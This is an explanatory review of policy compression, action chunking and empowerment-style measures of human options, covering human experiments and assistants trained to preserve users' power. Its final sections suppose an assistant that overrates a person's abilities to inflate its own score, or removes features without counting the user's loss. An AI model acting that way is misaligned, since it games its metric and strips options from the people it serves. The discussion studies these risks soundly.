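Keeping the same category for a while is a modest kind of memory. Van Dijk and colleagues tried this in a smaller world with two rooms, where the agent chooses a category and keeps it for two moves:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Choosing the category | 0.619 |
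| First move, given the category | 0.972 |
| Second move, given the category | 0.358 |
| Average per move | 0.974 |
| Average per move without levels or memory | 1.033 |

The average falls by 6%, and no single part handles more than 0.972 bits. The chain rule still holds at each moment. The category and the first move together take 1.591 bits, compared with 1.033 bits for an agent without levels. The agent with levels makes up for this on the second move, when it needs no more bits for the category.

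Van Dijk and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they were still testing this design on the larger grid. Van Dijk later reported the same pattern in his thesis. Combining levels with memory can reduce every part of the information load without raising the total or lowering performance, while using either one alone shifts the load elsewhere. Both studies used simulated agents with a single goal, so we can infer little about people from the size of the saving.

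### Detail only where it matters

An agent can also use less information by ignoring differences, as the simulated shop did when it recommended one item for a whole category. This doesn't require levels, but a hierarchy makes it easy to ignore differences in some places and keep them in others. Engineers use hierarchies this way in robot maps.

Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras (2017), in *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints*, gave a simulated agent two maps of the same area, one with 16 cells and one that merged each block of four. A parameter, β, set how much information the agent could process. The agent planned its route on the fine map when β was high and shifted to the coarse one as β fell. With unlimited resources, its plan scored −4.22, where the score includes penalties for moving and for hitting obstacles. At β = 0.5, it scored −4.33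 if its default policy was fitted to the task, but only −7.39 with a fixed default. So a good default made up for most of the shortage of processing. Moves on the coarse map also carried smaller penalties by design, which gave the agent another reason to use it.

That agent had to take both maps as given. Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras (2019), in *Q-Search Trees*, developed a way to derive the map from the agent's resources. It starts with one large square, which it can split into quarters, and it can split each quarter again. Splitting a square t changes the objective by

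p(t) [JS − H/β]

Here p(t) is the probability of the square, and H is the entropy of the split, which is 2 bits if the quarters are equally likely. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the quarters differ in whatever matters for the task, such as whether there is an obstacle. If all four quarters are empty, JS is zero and the split isn't worth making at any β. A split that has no net benefit on its own can still be worthwhile if it makes better splits possible further down.

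The information in the whole map is the sum of the information from each split. *A Dual Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions* (Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) builds on this property. For 16 equally likely cells, the first split, into quarters, contributes 2 bits. Splitting one quarter again adds only 0.5 bits, because the agent is in that quarter a quarter of the time. A map with detail in one corner therefore carries 2.5 bits, compared with 4 for full detail everywhere. The sum counts nothing twice because each small square lies inside exactly one larger square, so knowing the small square also identifies the larger one.

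An engineer often knows how much task-relevant information a map must keep, but not which β to use. Larsson and colleagues (2025) also give a method for calculating a suitable β from that requirement. Their methods assume that someone has already specified which information is relevant, and that would be hard to do for a person with many possible goals.

### What each saving means for a person

Hierarchies are associated with three kinds of saving: people can ignore some distinctions, divide the processing among parts with limited capacity, or reuse one decision over time. Each affects a count of someone's options differently.

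Dropping distinctions is the only one of the three that lowers I(S;A) itself. The person does fewer different things, but as with the twelve animals, they may draw finer distinctions when the stakes are higher, so using the category does not necessarily reduce their effective options.

Splitting a decision into levels helps only if the limit on information applies to each decision rather than to the total. A person who can handle only 3 bits in a single decision can choose among all 64 commands if they are arranged in eight menus of eight. If the person can handle only 3 bits over the whole task, the second step doesn't help. Because the same person has to attend to both steps, choosing from the larger set would usually take more time.

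People can also leave one level to another person or a system. In the medical example, the automated system does the sorting, so the specialist has to process 1 bit of information instead of 2.6. The risk, as in the call centre example, is that if the first step sends a case down the wrong branch and the person can't go back, they can't take the right action even if they know how. An estimate of their options therefore has to account for how reliable the sorting is and whether they can overrule it.

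How much information a person saves by reusing a decision depends on the order in which situations arrive. Suppose an office worker has eight templates, two for each of four types of document, all equally common. If the documents arrive shuffled, choosing a template takes 3 bits per document. If they arrive in batches of ten of the same type, choosing the type takes 2 bits once per batch and choosing the template takes 1 bit per document, for an average of 1.2 bits per document. Only the order differs, so a log that recorded how often each template was used, but not in what order, would be the same in both cases.

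## Do people simplify situations and chunk actions as the theory predicts?

The agents in the last two sections were simulated or invented. To test the theory on people, experimenters set up a task in which they know every situation, action and reward. They count how often a person takes each action in each situation and calculate I(S;A) from the counts. They then use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to find the highest average reward anyone could earn with that many bits, and compare it with what the person earned. In such tasks people do simplify when information is scarce, and many of their mistakes are the ones the theory predicts. But they earn less than the bits they use would allow. The evidence is also more mixed for sequences of actions than for single choices.

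### Coarser answers to harder questions

The ellipse experiment used the same payoffs as the twelve animals. Eleven people took part, including the study's lead author. They watched half-second clips of moving dots, some of which traced one of twelve ellipses, ranging from almost a straight line to almost a circle. They then pressed one of 21 buttons: twelve narrow ones (1 point if correct), six wider ones (0.8) or three very wide ones (0.6).

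The experimenters made the task harder by hiding the ellipse among more random dots, with three levels of difficulty, and by cutting the time to answer from 5 seconds to 450 milliseconds. Each of the six combinations had 600 trials, and the experiment took about seven hours per person. A simple computer program identified every ellipse, so even the hardest clips contained enough information to do so.

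People chose wider buttons as the conditions got harder, and the mutual information between ellipses and answers fell. Their accuracy changed much less, from about 70% at the first two noise levels to about 60% at the third. This resembles the calculation with the animals, where the chooser was right 72% to 75% of the time at every level and mainly changed how specific its answers were.

People's efficiency was only about 70%, though. The experimenters measured efficiency from a baseline of 0.2 points per trial, which a person can earn without looking at the clip by always pressing the same wide button. In the animal calculation, a chooser using 1.08 bits earns 0.58. A person using the same number of bits at 70% efficiency would earn 0.46, which is 70% of the way from 0.2 to 0.58. Calculating mutual information directly from 600 trials slightly overstates it, which would explain a little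 of the shortfall. When conditions became easier, people earned 0.22 more points per additional bit, close to the ideal of 0.21 in the model.

The experimenters tried several explanations for the missing 30%:

- People might have kept one default policy throughout instead of adapting it to each condition. With a fixed default that favours wide buttons, the model moves to narrower ones only once it uses the wide ones perfectly, and people moved much earlier.
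- The points might have had a different subjective value, for example because people disliked the risk of getting nothing. Fitting these values to each person lowered the average efficiency to about 60%. It also couldn't explain why people gave finer answers for ellipses near the two ends of the range.
- People might have felt that a near miss was better than a wild one. This does produce finer answers at the ends, but it also predicts that people would choose narrow buttons too often in the hard conditions.
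- People might see roundness imprecisely and then make the best choice given what they saw. Two models of this kind predicted new answers best overall, and both were among the top three models for nine of the eleven people.

The success of the last explanation is awkward for the theory because those two models include no penalty for processing information. The experimenters argue that the amount of perceptual noise plays the same role as β, since the clips weren't ambiguous and any noise had to come from limited processing. This is a reasonable description, but it leaves open whether people could have reduced the noise by trying harder, and therefore whether better pay would give them finer distinctions to act on.

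People might also have identified the ellipse first and then chosen the width of the button according to how confident they felt. And because the buttons supplied the categories, the experiment shows people choosing between levels of abstraction, but not how they form those levels.

### Leaning towards the usual action

The theory also predicts that when people process too little about a situation, their mistakes will lean towards the actions they take most often in other situations.

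Suppose each of three images has its own correct key, worth 1, and the other keys are worth nothing. One image comes up 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. At β = 3, with the best default, someone who sees one of the rarer images presses the right key 81% of the time, the common image's key 15% of the time and the remaining key 4%. In the standard reinforcement learning model, choices depend only on the value of each action, so each wrong key is pressed 4.5% of the time. Both ways of choosing are right 91% of the time overall, but choosing with the default uses 0.84 bits and choosing by value alone uses 0.90.

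*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) tested this prediction on 200 people recruited online. In each of three tasks, people learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three images. They did every task in a control condition and a test condition. The numbers in brackets below are effect sizes, calculated as the average difference between the two things compared, divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 means that about 60% of people differed in the same direction as the average, and an effect of 0.9 means that about 80% did.

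| Test condition | Policy complexity | Average reward | Use of the common key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image appears three times as often as each of the others | No clear change | Higher (0.34) | For the rarer images, people pressed it more than an equally bad key (0.25 and 0.15) |
| One key is right for all three images; two images also have a second right key | Lower (0.20) | Higher (0.89) | People preferred it to the second right key (0.31 and 0.34) |
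| People have 1 second to answer instead of 2; two images share a key in both conditions | Lower (0.50) | Lower (0.49) | People wrongly pressed it more often for the third image (0.32) |

The third task is the most informative. Under time pressure, people pressed the shared key more often for the image that needed a different one, but showed no clear increase in the corresponding errors for the other two images. If time pressure had just made them careless, they should have pressed all the wrong keys more often.

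Lai and Gershman compared their model with standard reinforcement learning and with a model that adds a limited working memory. Neither alternative explains why people would favour the common key. Both also predict that people with more complex policies will respond faster, but those people were slower in all three tasks (correlations between 0.51 and 0.67). In the information-cost model, we can think of each action as having a code, which is shorter for more common actions. If people read the code at a constant speed, actions that depend closely on the situation take longer.

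The effects are mostly small. In the second task, policy complexity fell only modestly, which is surprising because people could have earned the full reward with a policy complexity of zero bits by pressing the shared key every time, whereas a perfect score in the control condition required 1.58 bits. One possible reason is that people had to discover the shared key, and someone who has found a key that always works for an image has little reason to try the others.

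A heavier memory load should also strengthen the bias. Lai and Gershman checked this with data from an earlier experiment in which 40 people learned different numbers of images. People favoured the common key at every number of images, and the bias grew slightly but not steadily as the number increased. The evidence is weak because the experiment was not designed for this test.

Policy complexity was also fairly consistent within individuals, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.57 between tasks. Lai and Gershman could not tell whether this consistency reflects how much people are able to process or how much effort they chose to make. The difference matters a great deal when estimating a person's options, because someone who is only saving effort could do more if they had a reason to.

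### How many actions people consider

People can easily keep every possible action in mind when there are only three keys. Most real situations offer far more actions, and people usually consider only a few. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) reviewed evidence that the actions that come to mind tend to be good in general, even when they are bad in the current situation.

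Their simulations used 16 situations and 32 actions with random values, and the simulated agent considered only a sample of the actions. Sampling the generally good actions more often worked better than sampling all actions equally if the sample was small and the agent adapted little to the situation. Someone who will give a problem little thought does best by considering a few actions that work in almost any situation. The advantage of favoring generally good actions disappeared when the agent corrected statistically for the uneven sampling.

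Liu and Gershman then ran an experiment with six images and seven keys. Each image had one number key that earned 1 point and five that lost 0.18. The seventh key was a safe choice that always earned 0.2. Depending on the block, people had 2, 1 or 0.5 seconds to answer, and they lost a point if they were late. The experimenters showed them the correct keys in advance and gave them several practice blocks. Of 101 participants, 26 were excluded for missing too many deadlines, which left 75.

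Guessing among the number keys earns less than 0.02 points on average, so the safe key is the best choice for someone who remembers nothing. A person who remembers the keys for three images and presses the safe key for the rest uses four keys and earns 0.6 points per trial, with a policy complexity of 1.79 bits. Remembering the keys for all six images earns 1 point per trial, with a policy complexity of 2.58 bits.

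As the deadlines got shorter, people used fewer keys, pressed the safe key more often and had lower policy complexity. Those who used more keys tended to have more complex policies, with a correlation of 0.67. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since someone who uses k keys can't have a policy complexity above log2 k. But for most numbers of keys, people's complexities were not spread evenly below that limit, and they got closer to it as the number of keys rose from two to six. People who used more keys also earned more from an additional bit of complexity, as the simulations had predicted. So people seem to adjust the number of keys and the complexity of their policies together, without being told to.

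Thirteen of the 75 participants instead used six or seven keys with little regard to the image, and earned less than they would have by pressing the safe key every time. Counting the actions they took would give them more options than someone who reliably got three images right and pressed the safe key for the others. But they had fewer effective options, because they could not bring about the result they wanted. Liu and Gershman suggest that these participants had an unreliable memory of what each key was worth, which the model does not include.

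The number of keys people pressed is also an imperfect measure of the number they considered, because someone may think of a key and reject it. And the experimenters had pointed out every key beforehand, so participants never had to come up with an action themselves, as they would have to with an unfamiliar program.

### Why a predictable action costs fewer bits

In all of these experiments, the best action depended only on the image on the screen. In sequences, the previous action can also indicate what comes next, and the theory of chunking builds on this.

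Suppose an office worker uses four commands equally often: copy, paste, print and close. Paste always follows copy, and close always follows print, but the two pairs come in random order. If the worker chooses each command afresh, each choice takes 2 bits, so a pair takes 4. If the default for the next command depends on the last one, pasting after copying needs no further information. The worker then only has to choose which pair comes next, which takes 1 bit, so the same actions need a quarter of the information.

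In general, let A′ be the previous action. The default p0(a) becomes p0(a|a′), and the best such default is how often the person takes action a after a′. The average cost is then

I(S;A|A′) = H(A|A′) − H(A|S,A′)

If the previous action completely determines the next one, both terms on the right are zero, and the person doesn't need to look at the situation. *Policy compression* (Lai, 2024) calls this conditional policy compression. It explains how chunking can simplify behaviour without reducing the reward, provided that the situations follow a regular order. If they don't, a chunk saves information only by ignoring important differences between situations.

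Like van Dijk's figures for agents with memory, the formula leaves out the cost of storing the sequence.

If response times depend on bits, people should pause before a chunk and then move through it quickly. They should also favor chunking more when they have more to remember, because each action that a chunk makes predictable leaves more capacity for the rest.

The theory also predicts more errors when people have to override a strong default. Suppose that after hundreds of repetitions, the worker's default after copy is 97% paste and 1% for each of the other three commands. One day they need to close the file straight after copying. If closing is worth 1 and the other commands are worth 0, at β = 3 they choose correctly only 17% of the time, compared with 87% if their default were even across the four commands. At β = 8 the worker with the strong default is right 97% of the time, so paying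 attention can overcome it. But choosing the unusual command with certainty takes 6.6 bits, compared with 2 bits under an even default.

How rigid a chunk is depends on what people store. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* points out that researchers often define an action chunk as a sequence that runs regardless of the situations along the way. Hierarchical reinforcement learning also has multi-step units, but in these each action depends on the current situation, so the sequence can change partway through. Someone who had learned a unit of this kind would notice before pasting that the file needs closing, while someone who had learned a fixed sequence would notice only afterwards.

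### Do people chunk when it pays?

Lai tested these predictions in experiments and found that people do chunk actions to reduce mental load when the order of events makes it worthwhile. The resulting article is *Action chunking as conditional policy compression* (Lai, Huang and Gershman, 2025), listed in the Gershman Lab's *Working papers*.

*Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off* (Wu, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) studies chunking in a serial reaction time task, where people respond to a stream of cues one by one. Its model combines familiar pieces of the sequence into longer chunks when this improves a mixture of speed and accuracy. The model predicts that people will chunk more when the sequence actually consists of chunks, and that they will learn longer chunks when aiming for speed than when aiming for accuracy. A longer chunk lets people prepare more responses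 before the cues appear, but it also makes them more likely to press the wrong key when the sequence departs from the pattern.

In two experiments testing these predictions, people adapted their chunks to those in the sequence and traded speed against accuracy. This suggests that chunk length depends partly on what the task rewards, so two people with the same experience may have different chunks if one was in more of a hurry.

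*Chunking improves symbolic sequence processing and relies on working memory gating mechanisms* reports that people who chunked consistently while learning a sequence of symbols improved more than others, and that their mental workload fell further. But they also did better on a test of updating working memory. People with better working memory may both learn faster and chunk more consistently, so the comparison can't show that chunking caused the improvement.

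The clearest contrary evidence comes from a video game, a much richer setting than a row of keys. *Classic motor chunking theory fails to account for behavioural diversity and speed* compared actions inside players' chunks with the same types of actions outside them. It found no evidence that the chunked actions were faster. Players saved time between the actions of a chunk but lost most of it because the first action was slow. Skill made only a weak difference.

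We'd expect a slow start followed by quick actions if players retrieved the whole sequence at the beginning. But if fewer bits always meant less time, chunks should also be faster overall, since a chunked pair in the office example takes 1 bit instead of 4. The players' chunks were not faster overall. Perhaps players chunk for some other benefit, such as freeing their attention for the rest of the game. It's also possible that the sequences that looked like chunks in the recordings were not units in the players' memory.

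People also divide longer tasks into parts deliberately. Some experimenters make those parts visible by asking people to solve puzzles by writing short programs with subroutines, stored sequences that the program can reuse. People prefer programs that are short or easy to compress. In three maze experiments, the best predictor of people's accuracy was how often pieces of the sequence repeated or mirrored each other, including in mazes without a built-in pattern.

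These results fit the general idea that people look for compact descriptions of what they do. However, program length measures how much a person has to write down or remember, while the mutual information between situations and actions measures how closely they have to watch what is happening. A program can be long and still have zero mutual information if its actions never depend on the situation.

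### Information, computation or habit

People might chunk actions, or rely on a few common ones, for at least three reasons. Using more information about the situation might itself take mental effort. Working out what to do might take too long. Or repetition might strengthen certain responses, whether or not they save effort or time.

*Chunking as the result of an efficiency computation trade-off* (Ramkumar, Acuna and colleagues, 2016) explains chunking by the computation needed to plan a movement, which grows exponentially with the movement's length. By the same logic, someone who compares every sequence of four commands from a set of 64 must consider nearly 17 million sequences. Planning two commands and then the next two reduces this to about 8,000, but the result may be worse because the first half is planned without considering the second. This gives people a reason to use chunks even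 if situations come in no particular order, whereas conditional policy compression requires a regular order. Ramkumar and colleagues expect beginners to use many short chunks and then change them as planning gets easier with practice. Longer chunks after practice would also fit the information account, since people need time to learn which actions go together.

Simplifying to save time can also look like simplifying because information is hard to process. Suppose a quick answer takes 0.4 seconds and earns 0.6 points on average, and a careful one takes 0.8 seconds and earns 0.9. If the next trial starts at once, quick answers earn more per second (1.5 points compared with 1.1). With a 2-second gap after each answer, careful answers earn more per second (0.32 points compared with 0.25). So someone who finds thinking effortless would still simplify when trials follow one another quickly.

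*An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set size effects* (2024) describes an experiment with 198 participants, four images and four keys that set this gap to 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds. In this experiment and a second one, people adjusted their policy complexity to the value of time. At least part of the apparent penalty for each bit of complexity is therefore a penalty for the time it takes. An assistant that saves a person time might lead them to make finer distinctions, even if it doesn't make those distinctions any easier to draw.

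Habit is harder to rule out. In the usual account of practice, which *Repetition costs in sequence chunking* summarises, beginners retrieve and carry out actions one by one, then with practice bind them into units that they retrieve whole. Repetition alone could create these units. It could also produce the bias that Lai and Gershman found, because the common key was the one people had pressed most. Their rival models had no tendency to repeat frequent actions, so the comparison shows that people have such a tendency but not where it comes from. Lai and Gershman say that motor habits may have played a part.

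In a sense the theory is compatible with habit, since a person could build the best default just by repeating past actions, and the theory would then explain why the habit is useful. The two explanations predict different behaviour when a person has practised something that is no longer useful. For example, a key might be right for most images during a long training period but for only one afterwards. If the bias towards that key comes from the best default, it should disappear as soon as the person knows about the change, while a habit would wear off slowly. The theory also predicts that the bias should shrink when more is at stake, but none of the experiments with ellipses or image-and-key tasks was designed to vary the size of the rewards while keeping everything else the same.

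These tasks were also very small. The largest had 21 buttons, all on the screen at once, far fewer than the functions in the Word study. Participants knew what counted as a good result and received points for it immediately, and they had no reason to keep an action available for later. Lai and Gershman note that in games without an explicit reward, people sometimes seem to prefer more complex policies, which give them more control. But their own theory assumes that people prefer the simpler of two policies if the rewards are equal.

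The experiments give better evidence for the direction of the effects than for any particular value of β for a person at work. For example, they support the prediction that people under time pressure make coarser distinctions and rely more on common actions. Like a keystroke log, a person's policy complexity reflects only what they did, not everything they could have done.

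## How can a measure of someone's options take their chunks into account?

Two office workers know the same four commands for duplicating a document, but only one has stored the sequence as a chunk. The other has to make four decisions and can go wrong at each. Empowerment assumes an ideal user, so it is the same for both workers. Later measures come closer to a real user by limiting how many sequences the user can store, by using the user's actual behavior, or by estimating how well the user would do with each of many possible goals.

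### Keeping a limited repertoire

The most direct way to add a memory limit is to let the agent keep only a few action sequences. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Impoverished Empowerment*, did this for an agent that moves north, south, east or west on a grid with walls. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Take all sequences of a few moves, usually fewer than six, and calculate empowerment. This also gives the probability p(a) with which an ideal user would choose each sequence a.
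2. Sort the sequences into a fixed number of groups, so that the group reveals as much as possible about where the agent ends up. The sorting uses the information bottleneck, a method that compresses one variable while preserving what it reveals about another.
3. Keep one sequence from each group, the one that contributes most to empowerment. The contribution of a sequence is p(a) Σ p(s′|a) log2 [p(s′|a)/p(s′)], where s′ is the state it leads to.
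4. Extend each remaining sequence by every possible sequence of a few more moves, and return to step 2.

An agent that makes three moves can choose from 64 sequences, but these end in only 16 cells, so its empowerment is 4 bits and it needs only 16 sequences to keep all 4. If the agent is limited to 12 sequences, or 3.58 bits, the algorithm drops the four cells that the most sequences lead to.

The savings are much larger for long sequences. There are more than a billion (4¹⁵) sequences of 15 moves. An agent that builds them five moves at a time and keeps 16 after each stage examines 1,024 sequences in the first stage and 16 × 1,024 in each of the next two, for a total of 33,792. Anthony and colleagues compare the short exhaustive search to working memory and the sequences it keeps to long-term memory, though they tested only a simulated agent.

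### Rare results and frequent ones

The sequences that survive are quite unlike the chunks that people form. Anthony's (2017) thesis, *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, explains why. On such a grid, each end cell contributes about equally to empowerment, and the sequences that lead to a cell share its contribution, so a sequence counts for less when more sequences end in the same cell. On an open grid, only one three-move sequence ends three cells to the north, while nine end in the cell just north of the start. The algorithm drops the sequences that end in the near cell and keeps the one that ends in the far cell. When the agent could keep only four of the 4,096 six-move sequences, it typically kept ones whose end cells no other sequence reached.

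People mostly store the sequences they use often. Many people need to duplicate documents, so a word processor usually offers several ways to do it, and the algorithm would discard duplication early because of those alternatives. It would instead keep an odd combination of settings that produces a unique result. In the program with 64 commands, each command has its own result and contributes the same amount, so the algorithm would choose arbitrarily which six to keep.

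Noise improved the selection of move sequences. In a world with four doors, Anthony and colleagues gave each move a 5% chance of being random. The agent then tended to keep one sequence through each door, because random moves can easily make it confuse two sequences that end close together.

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, later got a similar effect without noise, by looking further ahead. For each sequence a, they ask where the agent could be after m more moves if it chose those moves at random:

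p(s″|a) = (1/N) Σ p(s″|a,b)

The sum runs over all N possible continuations b. Two sequences have a high strategic affinity if these distributions overlap a lot, and the algorithm now groups sequences by this overlap instead of by their immediate end states. From each group it keeps the sequence with the highest forecast of later empowerment. In one test, a box blocked the doorway to another room, and the agent could keep two of the 256 four-move sequences. Over 1,000 runs with three moves of look-ahead, two end positions accounted for 95% of the selections. With five moves, one end position accounted for 93%. The repertoire therefore depends heavily on the number of look-ahead moves, which someone has to choose.

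Grouping by overlapping futures is closer to how people use software. Someone who knows one way to turn a document into a PDF has little need for the other three. But neither version of the algorithm uses any information about how often the agent needs a result. To estimate a person's options, it makes more sense to replace the algorithm's list with the person's own. Let L be their chunk library, meaning the sequences they can start with one decision, including single commands. Their limited empowerment is then

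max I(A;S′), with A restricted to L

If all the results are distinct and reliable, this is the logarithm of the size of the library L. Someone with six commands and 16 chunks has log2 22, or 4.46 bits. The formula assumes they can use everything in the library equally well and nothing outside it.

### Measuring what people actually do

Writing down a person's chunk library is hard, and Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, avoid the need for one. Their measure, effective empowerment, is

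E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(Aₜ;S⁺|sₜ) ]

Here Aₜ is the person's action at step t, S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Instead of the best possible way of choosing actions, it uses the choices that the person really makes while working with the assistant. This is also easier to estimate, since recordings show how people behave now and not how they would behave at their best. (Unlike policy complexity, it looks forward, to how much the action affects later states.)

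A person's chunks affect this measure through their behaviour. Suppose the worker always pastes after copying and always closes after printing, each command has its own visible result, and we look only at that result. The first command of each pair carries 1 bit, because it could have been either copy or print. The second carries 0 bits, because the first determines it, so the average is half a bit per command. This works only if the recorded state includes the previous command. Otherwise, each command looks like a free choice among all four, and the estimate is 2 bits per command, four times too high.

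A more serious difficulty is that someone who always does the same thing in a situation has an effective empowerment of zero there, however many alternatives they know. The measure shares this weakness with a keystroke log. The main theorem of Myers and colleagues gets around it by assuming that the person's goals vary. If the goals are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable and the horizon is long enough, then

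√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where β is the person's inverse temperature. High effective empowerment then guarantees at least a certain average success. The theorem promises nothing to a person who has a few fixed goals, as most people at work do.

In the first test, an assistant moved blocks out of the way of a simulated person on a grid. With two blocks, it eventually did about as well as an earlier method, which estimates empowerment from how widely the outcomes of random actions vary. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better than the earlier method. The second test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained by imitation. The table gives the average rewards.

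| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, both rival methods did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The results show that effective empowerment can guide a useful assistant, at least for simulated people whose every action the assistant can see, but not that it counts a person's options correctly. Myers and colleagues point out that empowerment can also conflict with what people want. For example, a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having one.

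A later experiment involved real programmers. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, started from the fact that mutual information can't exceed entropy:

I(next word; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next word | text so far)

Typing a predictable word gives a programmer little influence over the program. An assistant should therefore write the predictable stretches and stop where the programmer has a real choice. To train one, Ellis and colleagues took existing programs, picked a random point in each, and used a language model to estimate the likelihood of the text that followed. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation whose likelihood stayed above a threshold, which was one in sixteen in the version they tested on people. The language model was not given the problem that the program was meant to solve. In effect, it served as a rough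 chunk library for programmers in general, not for the assistant's particular user.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version whose suggestions had a maximum length. Fourteen preferred the trained one. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. However, the trained assistant made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person instead of 333), and they were about half as long, so some people may have preferred it because it interrupted less. The study used competition-style problems and did not measure whether people could write a wider range of programs.

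### Asking how people would do with each goal

Goal-attainment power comes closest to the idea of effective options, because it asks what people would manage to do if they wanted something else. Heitzig and Potham define it in two steps. For each possible goal g, the capability C is 1 if the present state already satisfies the goal. Otherwise it is

C(s,g) = γ E[C(s′,g)]

where s′ is the next state if the person acts as the model predicts for someone with that goal. At a dead end C is zero. A goal that a person reaches in three steps with probability 0.8, and otherwise never reaches, has a C of 0.8γ³. The person's power is then

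I(s) = log2 Σ C(s,g)^ζ

with the sum over all goals. The exponent ζ controls how much reliability counts. Compare someone who can attain either of two goals for certain with someone who has an even chance at any of four. With ζ = 1 both have 1 bit. With ζ = 2 the first person still has 1 bit and the second has 0.

Heitzig and Potham require that power should rise when a person becomes better at a goal they can already reach fairly well and worse by the same amount at a harder one. This means ζ must be greater than 1. They favour ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. With that value, someone who can attain any of k goals for certain scores log2 k, and someone for whom each goal comes about with probability 1/k whatever they do scores −log2 k.

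They also proved that for a single decision by a fully rational person, with ζ = 1 and each outcome as a goal, goal-attainment power is never lower than empowerment. (For larger ζ, the same holds if one first subtracts a penalty for unpredictable outcomes from empowerment.) The two buttons that each work nine times in ten and otherwise do each other's job give an empowerment of 0.53 bits and a goal-attainment power of log2 (0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits. If the person presses the wrong button a quarter of the time, they reach each goal with probability 0.70 when they aim for it, and their goal-attainment power falls to 0.49 bits, while empowerment stays at 0.53 bits because the buttons haven't changed.

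The next table shows the measures for the program with 64 commands, each with its own reliable result, and the person whose default puts 15% on each of six familiar commands. For goal-attainment power, each result is a goal worth 1, ζ is 2, there is no discounting, and the person chooses by the exponential formula with that default.

| Measure | Information required about the person | Bits |
|---|---|---|
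| Empowerment | None | 6.00 |
| Empowerment limited to the six familiar commands | Which commands they can use | 2.58 |
| Effective empowerment, one command at the default rates | How often they use each command | 3.38 |
| Goal-attainment power, β = 3 | How they would choose for each goal | 1.89 |
| Goal-attainment power, β = 8 | How they would choose for each goal | 5.54 |

Only goal-attainment power depends on how much attention the person has available. The figure for β = 3 is low because the person often misses even the familiar commands. Because the measure is sensitive to mistakes, a longer menu can also lower a person's score. If the person spent a week on a single task that needed one command, their effective empowerment would drop to almost zero, although they would have lost no options.

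The result depends on the model of the person. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, where the measure first appeared under another name, suggest this one:

p(a|s,g) = ν p0(a|s,g) + (1 − ν) × softmax of β times the value of each action for goal g

With probability ν the person follows habit. Otherwise they deliberate, and the softmax makes better actions exponentially more likely. A chunk library could enter through the habitual part, p0. But during deliberation this model still has the person consider every action equally, including commands they have never heard of. At β = 3, someone who only deliberates picks the right command 24% of the time, whichever of the 64 it is. If the default is built into the exponential formula instead, the figures are 78% for familiar commands and 3% for the others. The two models give different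 probabilities for every command but almost the same total, 1.90 and 1.89 bits, so an assistant that looked only at the total couldn't tell which commands it needed to protect.

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version on a small grid where a locked door kept a simulated person from most of the cells. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. The person needed only ordinary steps to reach a cell, so the test provides no evidence about chunks.

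The measure depends on the list of goals as well as the model of the person. If someone lists "print the document" once for each of ten paper sizes, printing counts for up to ten times as much. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and offer an alternative in which every possible state is a goal. The result then depends on how finely the assistant's model of the world divides up its states, which someone also has to choose.

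### What happens when the library is wrong

Suppose a person can achieve any of 16 results, each through its own sequence of four commands. They make each decision correctly 90% of the time and can't undo mistakes. If they choose each command separately, they reach a given result 66% of the time, and their goal-attainment power is 2.78 bits (again with ζ = 2 and no discounting). If they have stored all 16 sequences as chunks, they need only one decision, so they succeed 90% of the time and have 3.70 bits. They would have the same power with about 7 certain options in the first case and 13 in the second.

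An assistant can make this mistake in either direction. If it doesn't know that the person has the chunks, it misses about six options' worth of ability. It might then rearrange the menus and break every one of those sequences without counting any loss. If it wrongly assumes that the person has the chunks, it overestimates their ability by the same amount. It might then remove a "duplicate document" button because it calculates that the person can manage without one.

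An estimate of effective empowerment can also miss a chunk that the person knows but didn't need during the recording, or include a sequence they have never learned because a language model trained on other people's work predicts it. In the limited-repertoire measure, the logarithm makes large errors look small. Overlooking half of someone's library lowers the estimate by 1 bit, whether the missing half contains three chunks or three hundred.

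Learning a chunk can also lower a person's measured power. Suppose the worker's default after copying is 97% paste and 1% for each of three other commands. If each of the four commands is a goal, this worker's power just after copying is 0.11 bits at β = 3, compared with 1.60 for someone whose default is even. By this measure, the worker lost most of their options by learning the chunk. But the measure gives all four goals equal weight, and the worker presumably formed the habit because they nearly always want to paste. If we weight the goals by the same 97% and 1%, the average of C² is 0.76 with the even default and 0.97 with the habit, so the chunk counts as a gain. Heitzig and Potham mention that an assistant could weight goals by its beliefs about what the person wants, though this gives up some of the neutrality that their measure was meant to have.

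An assistant's own estimate of a person's chunk library may also be biased. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, especially of human behaviour, and so lead to wishful thinking. An overly generous estimate of the library would be convenient in this sense, because it would raise the score without anyone having to help the person.

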